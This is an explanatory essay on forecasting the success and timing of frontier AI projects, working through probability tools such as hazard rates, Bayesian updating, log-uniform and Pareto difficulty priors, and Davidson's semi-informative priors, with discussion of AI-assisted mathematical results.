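# Forecasting whether and when frontier AI projects succeed under uncertainty about architectures and task difficulty

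## What is being forecast, and the probability tools needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. People call them frontier developers because they train the most capable current models. In forecasting, a project is one developer's sustained effort towards AGI or a milestone the developer has named along the way.

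Investors, regulators and safety researchers have reasons to ask whether and when a particular project will succeed. They can see released models, public statements and some measurements, but little of the developer's research, and even the developer doesn't know how much work is left. The forecast therefore has to be a set of probabilities, and the first step is to define the events it covers.

### Whether, and when

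"When will this developer get there?" is really two questions. One is whether the project ever succeeds. The other is when, supposing it does.

Two forecasts can have the same median date, the date by which success is as likely as not, but differ widely in the chance of eventual success. Suppose an observer gives each of two developers an even chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2032. For the first developer, nearly all the remaining probability falls between 2033 and 2040, because the observer is confident of success and unsure only how long it will take. For the second, nearly all of it falls on "never", because the observer thinks the method will either work soon or not at all. The chance of success by 2040 might be 95% for the first and 52% for the second.

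The forecast date of success may have no median. If a forecaster thinks a project has a 40% chance of ever succeeding, there is no date by which success is at least 50% likely. A forecaster who gives a median anyway has either assumed eventual success or counted only the cases that succeed.

A forecast given as a single date can also be one of several statistics, which readers mix up. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had to publish a clarification after newspapers wrote about its new forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the modal year (the single most likely year), the median date, and the date a model produces when the modeller sets every input to its median. Several newspapers had compared an old modal year with a new date of the third kind, so part of the change they reported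 came from comparing different statistics.

### What counts as success

These numbers mean little until the forecaster says what the project has to achieve. Even AGI has more than one definition. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a 2021 study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, adds the condition that the AI must do the work for no more money than a human would charge. A system that matched a good lawyer at a thousand times the fee would not meet this definition, though it would meet one without the cost condition.

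Forecasters of particular projects often prefer narrower milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI good enough that a leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI good enough that a developer would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. SAR is a higher bar because research requires not only coding but also what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. AGI is broader still, since an AI could be superb at AI research but poor at other tasks, such as those that depend on vision.

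Both milestones depend on a choice the developer would make, which ties them to the project's real work rather than to a test score. But developers are unlikely to fire all their staff to check whether a milestone has been reached, so outsiders will have to infer it.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the target is defined. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Occupations are made of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably reflects how people respond to wording as much as what they expect to happen. Careful forecasters also give different dates for different definitions, though the gap is smaller. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought SAR likely to arrive during 2027, but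 gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

A label's meaning can also change over time. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the 2025 scenario AI 2027, an SAR had to match the top human in the field at every part of AI research, work more quickly, and cost so little that a developer could use many copies at once. The 2026 definition depends instead on which workforce the developer would choose. A large population of AIs, each slightly worse than the best human, might meet the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one. Comparing SAR forecasts from those two years therefore requires checking which definition each one used.

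Developers' own announcements need the most work before they can be checked. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to turn this into a checkable forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt specified that such AI could run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company in most fields, and handle the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The forecast would have failed if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027.

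It was still unclear how confident Anthropic had been. Its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", and Greenblatt interpreted them as a probability of about 50%. Greenblatt's own estimate at the time was around 6%. Anthropic's level of confidence matters for scoring because a forecaster who says 50% and turns out wrong hasn't necessarily made a mistake. OpenAI's two target dates, September 2026 for an AI research "intern" and March 2028 for a full AI researcher, raise the same questions.

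Some people use "timelines" to mean the time until an event other than the arrival of a capability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists such end points as the first large effect on the physical world or the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These may be far from the date on which a project succeeds.

### One project or the whole field

Most published forecasts are about the field as a whole. Davidson estimates the chance that anyone builds AGI by a given year, and the AC milestone refers to a leading developer, whichever company that is. Neither forecast applies directly to a named project.

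If four projects each have a 20% chance of success by some date and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%. If at most one can succeed, it is 80%. Real projects fall somewhere between the first two cases. They use similar architectures and buy from the same chipmakers, and their researchers read the same papers, so whatever stops one project may well stop the others.

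The relation between the forecast for the field and the forecast for a single project can also shift over time. When one developer pulls ahead, the forecast for the field goes up, but a lagging developer's chances may rise if it copies the leader's methods or fall if its investors leave. It also matters whether the question is about reaching AGI or reaching it first. Only one project can be first, so the projects' probabilities of being first can't add up to more than 100%, while their probabilities of eventually reaching AGI can.

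### Three things the observer doesn't know

The first unknown is difficulty, the total effort the problem needs, which nobody knows until someone has solved it. The second is whether the project has a valid approach. An approach is a candidate way of solving the problem, such as a model architecture together with its training method. It is valid if it would succeed given enough effort, and flawed if no amount of effort would make it succeed. The third unknown is the outside contributors, everyone beyond the project whose ideas, code, chips, power, money or permission it needs.

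A rough forecast multiplies three probabilities, each of which takes the earlier ones as given:

P(success by a date) = P(valid approach) × P(contributors deliver in time) × P(effort by that date is enough)

If the three probabilities are 70%, 80% and 50%, their product is 28%. An observer who considered only the amount of work left would have estimated 50%. Uncertainty about the approach mainly affects whether the project succeeds, while uncertainty about difficulty mainly affects when. Contributors can affect both, since a late power station delays the project by months and a withdrawn permission may end it.

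### The probability tools

**Cumulative probability** is the chance that success has come by a given date. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the cumulative probability of reaching the AC milestone at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Subtracting the earlier figure from the later one gives the chance for the interval between them, so he gave 40% to the five years from mid-2027 to mid-2032 and another 40% to the more than fifty years from then to 2085. A tail that long is one way to express doubt that the milestone will ever be reached.

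The **hazard rate** is the chance of success in the next year, or the next unit of effort, given no success so far. If the cumulative probability of success is 20% at the end of one year and 40% at the end of the next, the hazard rate for the second year is the 20-point increase divided by the 80% chance of no success by the end of the first year, or 25%.

Davidson built a forecast on this idea, treating every year since the field began in 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. After N failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + m), where 1/m is the chance one would have given the first year. With m = 100, the hazard rate starts at 1/100 and falls to 1/164 after the 64 failures up to the end of 2020. Multiplying the chances of failure for each year from 2021 to 2036 gives about 91%, which leaves about 9% for AGI by 2036.

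The underlying chance of success is constant in this model, but the hazard rate falls because each failure is evidence that this chance is low. Setting m = 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, which implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies a 91% chance of AGI within the field's first ten years, which is why Davidson wanted a lower starting probability.

Davidson's estimates still show how much a forecast can depend on the unit used to count trials, although the figures are dated and Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were. The central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% when trials were measured in calendar years to 15% when they were measured by growth in computing power. A project that expands its effort quickly gets through more trials each year, so its yearly hazard rate can rise even while its hazard rate per unit of effort falls.

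**Bayes' rule** says how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the one after it is the posterior. Suppose an observer starts out 60% sure that a developer's approach is valid. A valid approach, the observer thinks, had a 50% chance of producing a certain intermediate result by now, and a flawed one only 10%. The result hasn't come. Then:

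P(valid, given the miss) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 45%

If the result had arrived, the posterior would have been 0.30/0.34, or about 88%. The miss lowers the observer's probability less than a hit would have raised it, because a valid approach still had a 50% chance of missing.

Lifland and colleagues did much the same thing by simulation in November 2026. They generated futures with their model, kept the ones that matched a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress, and based their forecast on them. Even the most aggressive version of the model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speedup that large. Evidence this surprising also raises the chance that the model is wrong, so the group looked for the fault.

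The last tool is a **distribution that leaves some probability on "never"**. The chance of success by a given date is s × G, where s is the chance that the project ever succeeds and G is the chance that success comes by that date if it comes at all. If s is 60% and G reaches 50% at the end of 2030, the chance of success by then is 30%. If 2030 passes without success, the chance that the project ever succeeds drops to 0.30/0.70, or 43%. A forecaster who left out "never" would still assume eventual success and only predict a later date.

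Davidson's formula is incomplete on its own because its cumulative probability approaches 100% given enough years. Davidson therefore gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight on any forecasting approach under which AGI would probably exist already.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. Such forecasts can help show where people disagree, because even two people who disagree completely about the assumption can compare their answers. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), the AI evaluator METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding prediction records. In one question, they had to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and give the chance that progress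 would speed up more than threefold.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread when the condition is left unstated. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project described its considered forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world. In practice its members hadn't thought much about whether they were allowing for a deliberate slowdown, and some had assumed there would be none. In August 2026 they decided that their future forecasts would assume work goes as fast as is technically feasible. They considered this more informative than guessing at the likelihood of various slowdowns. That is a fair reason for people whose expertise is in the technology, but a difference between a January date and an August date may partly reflect a change in what was being forecast.

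An unconditional forecast weights the chance of success in each scenario by the chance of that scenario. If the chance of success by some date is 60% at full speed and 20% with a slowdown, and the chance of full speed is 70% and of a slowdown 30%, the unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

By late 2026 the full-speed assumption was in doubt. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic then committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of such waits. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything, by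 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

So the two kinds of forecast might differ by about a month if developers do no more than this. They would differ far more under the policy Lifland (2026) advocates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which is to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks it would take many years of delay to make the risk very small. An observer who starts from a full-speed forecast has to add a separate political judgement about how likely governments and developers are to agree to anything like this.

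## Estimating the difficulty of a problem nobody has solved

An organisation that wants to give every child a laptop can estimate the effort, because it knows what a laptop costs and how many children there are. The effort of inventing AGI is harder to estimate, because someone only has to do it once and there are no finished AGI projects to average over. A guess at the total could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

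A forecaster can estimate usable probabilities even when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed one way to do this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014).

### A flat range of difficulties

In this model every problem has a difficulty D, measured in dollars, researcher-years or some other unit of effort. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem. D is fixed, but nobody knows it even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggested a rough test of whether a forecaster is this uncertain, which is that they assign no more than 30% probability to any factor-of-ten range, such as 100 to 1,000.

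Someone this uncertain will have a broad, smooth spread of belief on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The model replaces that spread with a log-uniform distribution, which is flat on this scale from x, the lowest plausible difficulty, to y, the highest. D is therefore as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000.

The width of the box is ln(y) − ln(x), or ln(y/x). The chance that a project has succeeded by the time it has spent z is the share of the box that z has covered:

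P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the range runs from 10 to 10,000 units of effort, each factor of ten gets a third of the probability, so the range is slightly too narrow for the 30% test. Before the work starts, every doubling of effort within the range has the same chance of success, ln(2)/ln(1,000), or about 10%.

Now suppose the project has spent 100 units and failed. That rules out every difficulty up to 100, so the forecaster spreads the whole probability over what is left, from 100 to 10,000:

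P(success in the next doubling) = ln(2) / ln(10,000/100) = 0.69/4.61 ≈ 15%

Failure has raised the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds from 10% to 15%, but that doubling takes 100 units, while the first took only 10. The chance of success from one extra unit of effort, 1/(z × ln(y/z)), has fallen from about 1.4% at the start to about 0.2%.

The lower limit x drops out of the calculation, so the forecaster doesn't have to defend it. The upper limit still matters, but raising it a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, lowers the estimate only from 15% to 7.5%. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that even a bad guess about how much work remains will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of about ten, because the answer depends on the logarithm of the guess.

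To turn effort into dates, the forecaster needs the project's spending plan. If a project that has spent 100 units doubles its total within a year, its chance for that year is 15%. If it spends only 10 more units, the chance is about 2%. When total spending grows at a steady rate f, each year until the end of the range has the same chance of being the year of success, as seen from today:

P(success in a given year) = p × ln(1 + f) / ln(y/z)

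Here p is the chance that the solution lies within the range. Cotton-Barratt used nuclear fusion as an example, supposing a 50% chance of success by the time people had spent a hundred times as much as they had so far. If cumulative spending on fusion grew by 5% a year, the formula would give about a 0.5% chance of success per year.

### Problems with no solution

The 15% in the worked example assumes that a solution exists. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with AI, to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain equations can be run backwards (Fortune, 2026). Mathematicians who had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture were therefore attempting something impossible. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in geometry, which had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI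 keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Forecasts of when either conjecture would be proved should have included some probability that it never would be.

Suppose the forecaster in the example had started with a 30% chance that the problem was impossible. The other 70% goes into the box, and a third of the box lies below 100 units. The chance of seeing no success by then was therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 77%. After the failure:

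P(impossible) = 0.30/0.77 ≈ 39%

P(success in the next doubling) = 0.61 × 15% ≈ 9%

The longer the project goes without success, the more this allowance matters.

| Effort spent without success | Chance for the next doubling if the problem is certainly solvable | Chance that it is impossible | Chance for the next doubling, allowing for that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 7% |
| 100 | 15% | 39% | 9% |
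| 1,000 | 30% | 56% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 81% | 19% |

The 100% in the last row comes from the box's upper limit. A forecaster who assumes the problem can be solved with at most 10,000 units becomes more confident after every failure, and is certain of success just before spending reaches that limit. If the same forecaster starts with a 30% probability that the problem is impossible, they end up mostly convinced that it has no solution.

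In a comment under the Global Priorities Project article, Cotton-Barratt suggested skipping this updating and multiplying by one's present estimate of the chance that the problem is solvable. This works as long as that estimate already accounts for the failure. If the forecaster puts the chance that the problem is unsolvable at 30% after the failure, the answer is 0.7 × 15%, or 10.5%. If the 30% is from before the work began, the answer is 9%.

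Human brains already do what AGI would have to do, which is a good reason to keep the allowance for AGI being impossible small. Davidson started with 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most sceptical one. The allowance for failure should be larger for a single project, because a project can also fail on a solvable problem by using a flawed approach.

### The Pareto distribution

The box needs an upper limit, and a forecaster may have no idea where to put it. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed using a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under this distribution, a problem still unsolved after z units of effort will remain unsolved after Z units with probability (z/Z)^α, where a larger α makes this probability fall faster as Z grows. The hazard rate is α/z, so the chance of success during the next doubling of total effort is 1 − 2^(−α), however much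 effort the project has already used.

One of their justifications was dimensional analysis. A hazard rate is measured per year, and the only length of time an ignorant observer knows is the time t that has already passed, so the rate must be some constant divided by t.

They also derived the Pareto distribution from Laplace's rule. Suppose the yearly hazard rate λ is constant and the observer initially considers every value of λ equally likely. The chance of no success for t years is e^(−λt), so a long failure makes high values of λ less likely. Averaging λ over the updated probabilities gives an expected hazard rate of 1/t, which is the hazard rate of a Pareto distribution with α = 1. A third justification came from stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent quantities that follow them are added together. Except for the normal distribution, they have tails that thin out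 in the same way as a Pareto distribution's.

These arguments support the shape of the distribution better than any particular value of α, and the value matters a great deal. With α = 1, the next doubling has a 50% chance of success; with α = 0.5, it has 29%. After 100 units, the box in the worked example behaves much like a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.22. Most people will find it easier to say how hard a problem could plausibly be than to estimate α, which is a practical reason to prefer the box.

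A Pareto distribution also implies that success could come at any minute, which was plainly false of AGI in 2013. Fallenstein and Mennen therefore forecast the "time to taxi", the time until researchers have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. AGI itself could still be many years away at that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published their work, compared this in its announcement, *New Paper*, to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off.

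The probabilities that circulate for this event come from an AI-generated abstract of the paper and are inconsistent. The abstract gives a 13% chance that taxiing starts within 30 years and a 20% chance that it starts between 40 and 90 years from now. But a Pareto curve with 13% in the first 30 years can put at most about 17% in the later period. With α = 1 and 60 years of past effort, the later period gets 20% but the first 30 years get 33%, so the 13% is probably the mistake.

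That version of the curve also shows why the two recommended putting much more weight on short-term strategies. Its median is 60 years away, but it gives a 14% chance of taxiing within ten years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives less than 1%.

### Counting failed years

The Pareto distribution gives poor forecasts near the start of a project. With α = 1, after one year of failure it gives a 50% chance of success in the second year, just as after 30 years of failure it gives a 50% chance of success in the next 30. The first estimate is far too high for AGI, since anyone could have guessed beforehand that AGI would be hard.

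Davidson's formula avoids this with the low starting probability described earlier. The full version, in Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, adds a second adjustable number. After n failed trials, the hazard rate for the next trial is:

1 / (N + n/v)

The first-trial probability is 1/N. The number of "virtual successes", v, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting value. With N = 300 and v = 1, the forecaster behaves as if they had already seen one success in 300 trials. With v = 10, they behave as if they had seen ten successes in 3,000 trials, so new failures barely change their estimate.

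Davidson chose v by asking which updates looked sensible. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success. The hazard rate falls to 1/1,100 if v = 0.1, which seems an overreaction to a mildly surprising run of failures, and only to 1/110 if v = 10, which seems too small a change. Values of 0.5 and 1 give 1/300 and 1/200, and Davidson used 1 for most of the calculations. After very many failures, the first-trial probability stops mattering, and the formula turns into a Pareto distribution with α equal to v.

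Now take a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and calendar years as trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) counts 65 failed years from the field's founding in 1956 up to 2021. The hazard rate for 2022 is then 1/365, for 2023 it is 1/366, and so on. The chance of failing in all 15 years to the end of 2036 is:

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379 = 364/379 ≈ 96%

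That leaves 4% for AGI by the end of 2036. (Davidson counted 64 failed years and 16 to come, and got 4.2%.)

With the same starting probability, the 65 years of failure lowered the forecast for a 15-year period only from 4.8% to 4%. Anyone who thinks 4% is too low or too high has to argue about the 1/300. Davidson drew the same lesson about the claim that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long. Decades of failure are a good reason not to be confident of early success, but a very low forecast has to come mostly from an initial belief that the problem is extremely hard.

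### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson compared AGI with four reference classes, each of which suggested a value or a limit for the yearly chance.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 as a conservative estimate, 1/50 as an optimistic one | Most |
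| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. All of them succeeded, so a forecast based on their record alone would be too optimistic. The conservative estimate is meant to correct for this and amounts to a 25% chance of success within a hundred years.

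The second class is a check on the whole method. If scientific fields are working on ten transformative technologies and each gets a generous yearly chance of success, the forecaster would expect one to transform the world every few years. The third class uses the rarity of past transformations to limit the chance of another. It assumes there have been only two, so the limit could easily be wrong.

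The best data is on mathematical conjectures. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), a study for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and when, if ever, they were settled. Using a statistical method that accounts for conjectures that are still open, Bergal found that the share left unsettled fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. This gives a yearly hazard rate of ln(2)/117, or about 1/169, which is the source of Davidson's 1/170.

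An exponential curve has a constant hazard rate, so on this evidence a conjecture that had been open for two centuries was as likely to be resolved in the next year as a new one. This is compatible with a Pareto distribution of difficulty, in which the hazard rate per unit of effort keeps dropping, because the number of mathematicians has grown. If difficulty follows a Pareto distribution and total effort grows by a steady percentage each year, the yearly hazard rate is constant. The data fit this account, but they fit equally well if all the conjectures were about equally hard.

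The sample is also biased. Bergal pointed out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, which makes problems look easier than they are. But very hard conjectures may become famous because they are hard, which would make problems look harder.

Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from the resulting numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would have produced a much lower starting probability. Davidson settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for that probability. Going from the bottom of the range to the top alone raises the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 1.5% to 9%.

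### Counting research and computing power instead

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson's second kind of trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. Davidson uses percentages because each 1% advance in technology seems to involve a similar amount of real progress, even though it takes more and more effort.

To carry the 1/300 over, Davidson assumed that it described a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research was growing at about 11%. At that speed, each calendar year contains about 2.5 years' worth of ordinary progress, since ln(1.11)/ln(1.043) ≈ 2.5. The 64 failed years become 159, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 become 40:

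P(AGI by 2036) = 40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

Faster growth adds to the failures as well as to the chances still to come, which is why the forecast only doubles.

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Using it requires an estimate of how much computing power a given increase in research is worth. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a certain level of image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research had roughly doubled in that time. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power, and got a forecast of about 10%.

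Other estimates were based on biology. One assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, which Davidson put at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Another used all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Averaging these with the first method's estimate brought the computing-based forecast to 15%.

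For the final figure, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then updated these weights to account for the failure to develop AGI so far. For example, if one rule had given an 80% chance of AGI by 2020 and another only 1%, a forecaster who began with equal confidence in the two should now put 83% on the second, because it made failure by then much more likely. After this adjustment, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

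### Start dates and other choices

The starting year could also be 1945, when the first digital computers appeared, or 2000, when a machine with roughly the power of a human brain first became affordable, rather than 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar-year trials, Davidson found that these choices move the forecast only between 4.1% and 4.8%. The starting year matters more with a more optimistic first-trial probability. At 1/50, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast from 12% to 19%, because it leaves out 44 years without success.

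A critic could argue that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times and start counting in 5000 BC, which gives a forecast of about 0.2%. Davidson replied that a year in the ancient world contained much less technological progress than a modern one. Weighted by progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to about 139 modern years, and the forecast rises to 3.1%.

The size of a trial can also distort the result. Under Laplace's original rule, switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the chance of AGI in the field's first ten years from 91% to 99%, though nothing about the world has changed. Davidson avoided this by deciding how likely success should be over several decades and working back to the chance per trial, so that using smaller trials makes almost no difference.

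Another worry is that the method would assign a real chance to almost anything, including the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answered that the inputs would differ, because alchemists started centuries ago, few people still work on the problem, and most experts think it impossible. This is fair, but it requires a lot of trust in whoever chooses the inputs. One way to justify that trust would be to test the method on technologies that people expected in 1920 and see how often the forecasts came true. Davidson suggested such a test as future research.

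The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson defended the results by arguing that the curve this assumption produces has a limited effect on them. He expected two forecasters' forecasts for 2036 to differ by less than a factor of two, whatever curves they used, if they agreed on how hard the problem looked at the start, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort will grow. He admitted that his argument for this was not conclusive.

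### When the difficulty has limits

The methods behave differently when the problem's difficulty has a known minimum or maximum. The Global Priorities Project article describes a task that includes 1,000 units of routine work on top of an unknown part. Its difficulty can't be below 1,000, and much of the probability may lie just above that figure. The article also describes a problem with a slow but certain solution that takes 100,000 units of work. A quicker method might exist, but the difficulty can't be higher than 100,000, so the probability has a spike there.

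Davidson's formula handles upper limits poorly because its tail is so long. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. To leave only 10% of the probability above 10⁴⁰, the formula has to put more than half below 10²³, close to the starting point. Raising the 90% to 95% puts more than half below 10²¹. Slightly more confidence about the upper limit shouldn't force the forecaster to conclude that success is almost immediate.

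Davidson recommended and used a log-uniform distribution for such cases. Its lower limit was 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, on the theory that developers would need to run an AGI at least that long to get it working. Its upper limit was 10⁴¹ operations, the figure for evolution. Davidson assigned a 20% probability to AGI needing even more, which left 4% for each of the 20 factors of ten between the limits.

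The largest training run at the time, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had used about 3 × 10²³ operations without producing AGI. That ruled out about two and a half of the factors, or 10% of the probability. If computing became a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and spending on the largest run rose from $4.6 million to $100 million, training runs would cover another 3.3 factors:

P(AGI by 2036) = (3.3 × 4%) / 90% ≈ 15%

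Increasing the budget a thousandfold, to $100 billion, only doubled the forecast, to 29%, which is typical of this kind of model. But the forecasts are about four to seven times the 4% forecast based on calendar years, and most of that difference comes from assuming the limits are correct. A forecaster who uses these limits should have a better reason for them than that the model requires two numbers.

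### The progress these methods ignore

All of these priors leave out most of what people know about AI. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not yet arrived. The result is a starting point that forecasters should then adjust using other evidence.

In 2021 the missing evidence made the near-term forecasts too high. The formula gave the next year its full share of the probability, even though AI systems were obviously not about to match humans at everything. Davidson suggested ruling out the years in which AGI clearly wouldn't arrive. Ruling out the years through 2025 lowered the central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI, so the framework gives roughly 4.6% today if its other inputs stay the same.

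Few people who follow the field would now accept that number. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Their forecast relies on measured capabilities, which Davidson's framework excludes. This suggests that a count of failures can contribute little to a good forecast in 2026, though the framework may have been sound in 2021.

Cotton-Barratt faced the same objection, since we can safely assume that spending another $100 on fusion today won't solve it today. The reply in the Global Priorities Project article was that such short-term errors matter little when deciding whether research deserves more money. That is reasonable for a funder, who cares about the benefit over many decades, but it is less helpful for forecasting whether a developer will succeed by next year.

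### What AI's mathematical results do to the base rates

The conjectures in Bergal's sample came from a period, now over, when people did mathematics without much help from AI. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model had made ten further mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

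Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) describes this as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September. Bergal's base rate can't account for such a year. If each of 100 famous open problems had the historical yearly chance of about 1/170 of being solved, mathematicians would settle one every 20 months on average. The chance of settling four or more in a single year would be about 0.3%. Navier-Stokes, Riemann and the two counterexamples already make four.

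A forecaster who relied on the age of the Riemann hypothesis would also have done badly. By 2026 it had been open for 167 years, and both Bergal's rate and a Pareto distribution with α = 1 give it about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any particular year. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. People who used more than base rates did better, but their estimates were still years too late. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 only a week before.

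One explanation is that the problems were as difficult as people thought, and AI supplied the missing effort very quickly. This fits Cotton-Barratt's model, which measures difficulty in effort. The mistake would be using years as a proxy for effort after the amount of effort made per year had changed.

The other explanation is that a problem can be hard for people and much easier for AI. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. People had toyed with these ideas but had not put them together. In that case, a century of human failure shows that the problem is hard for humans, but it is much weaker evidence of how long an AI will need.

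AI might also have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis makes this less convincing, because people had named it as the result to watch for before AI solved it, rather than picking it out afterwards.

The direct effect on Davidson's forecast is small, since mathematical conjectures were the least informative of the four classes. But the other classes have the same weakness. The 75-year median for ambitious technologies is based on research by human scientists, while AI now does a growing share of the research that is supposed to lead to AGI.

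Davidson's researcher-year trials can include this work. In a field growing at 11% a year, a normal year adds 11% to the total research done so far. If AI multiplied one year's research by ten, that year would add 110%, as much as seven normal years. Calculated from the end of 2026 with the same 1/300 as before, the chance of AGI in the next year would rise from about 0.5% to about 3.6%. If AGI didn't arrive in that year, it would also count as seven years of failure.

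The factor of ten is only an illustration, and mathematics is a poor guide to the real number. A computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI can try many ideas and find out which work. Much AI research instead needs expensive experiments with unclear results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Estimating how much AI has increased the effort going into AGI requires measurements of AI research itself.

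## What failure shows when the approach may be wrong

If a developer has spent five years on one architecture without reaching AGI, the architecture may be flawed, and a different one might succeed quickly. Or the architecture may be valid but the problem hard, in which case the developer should perhaps continue and everyone should expect a long wait. The lack of results looks the same in either case to outsiders, and often to the developer.

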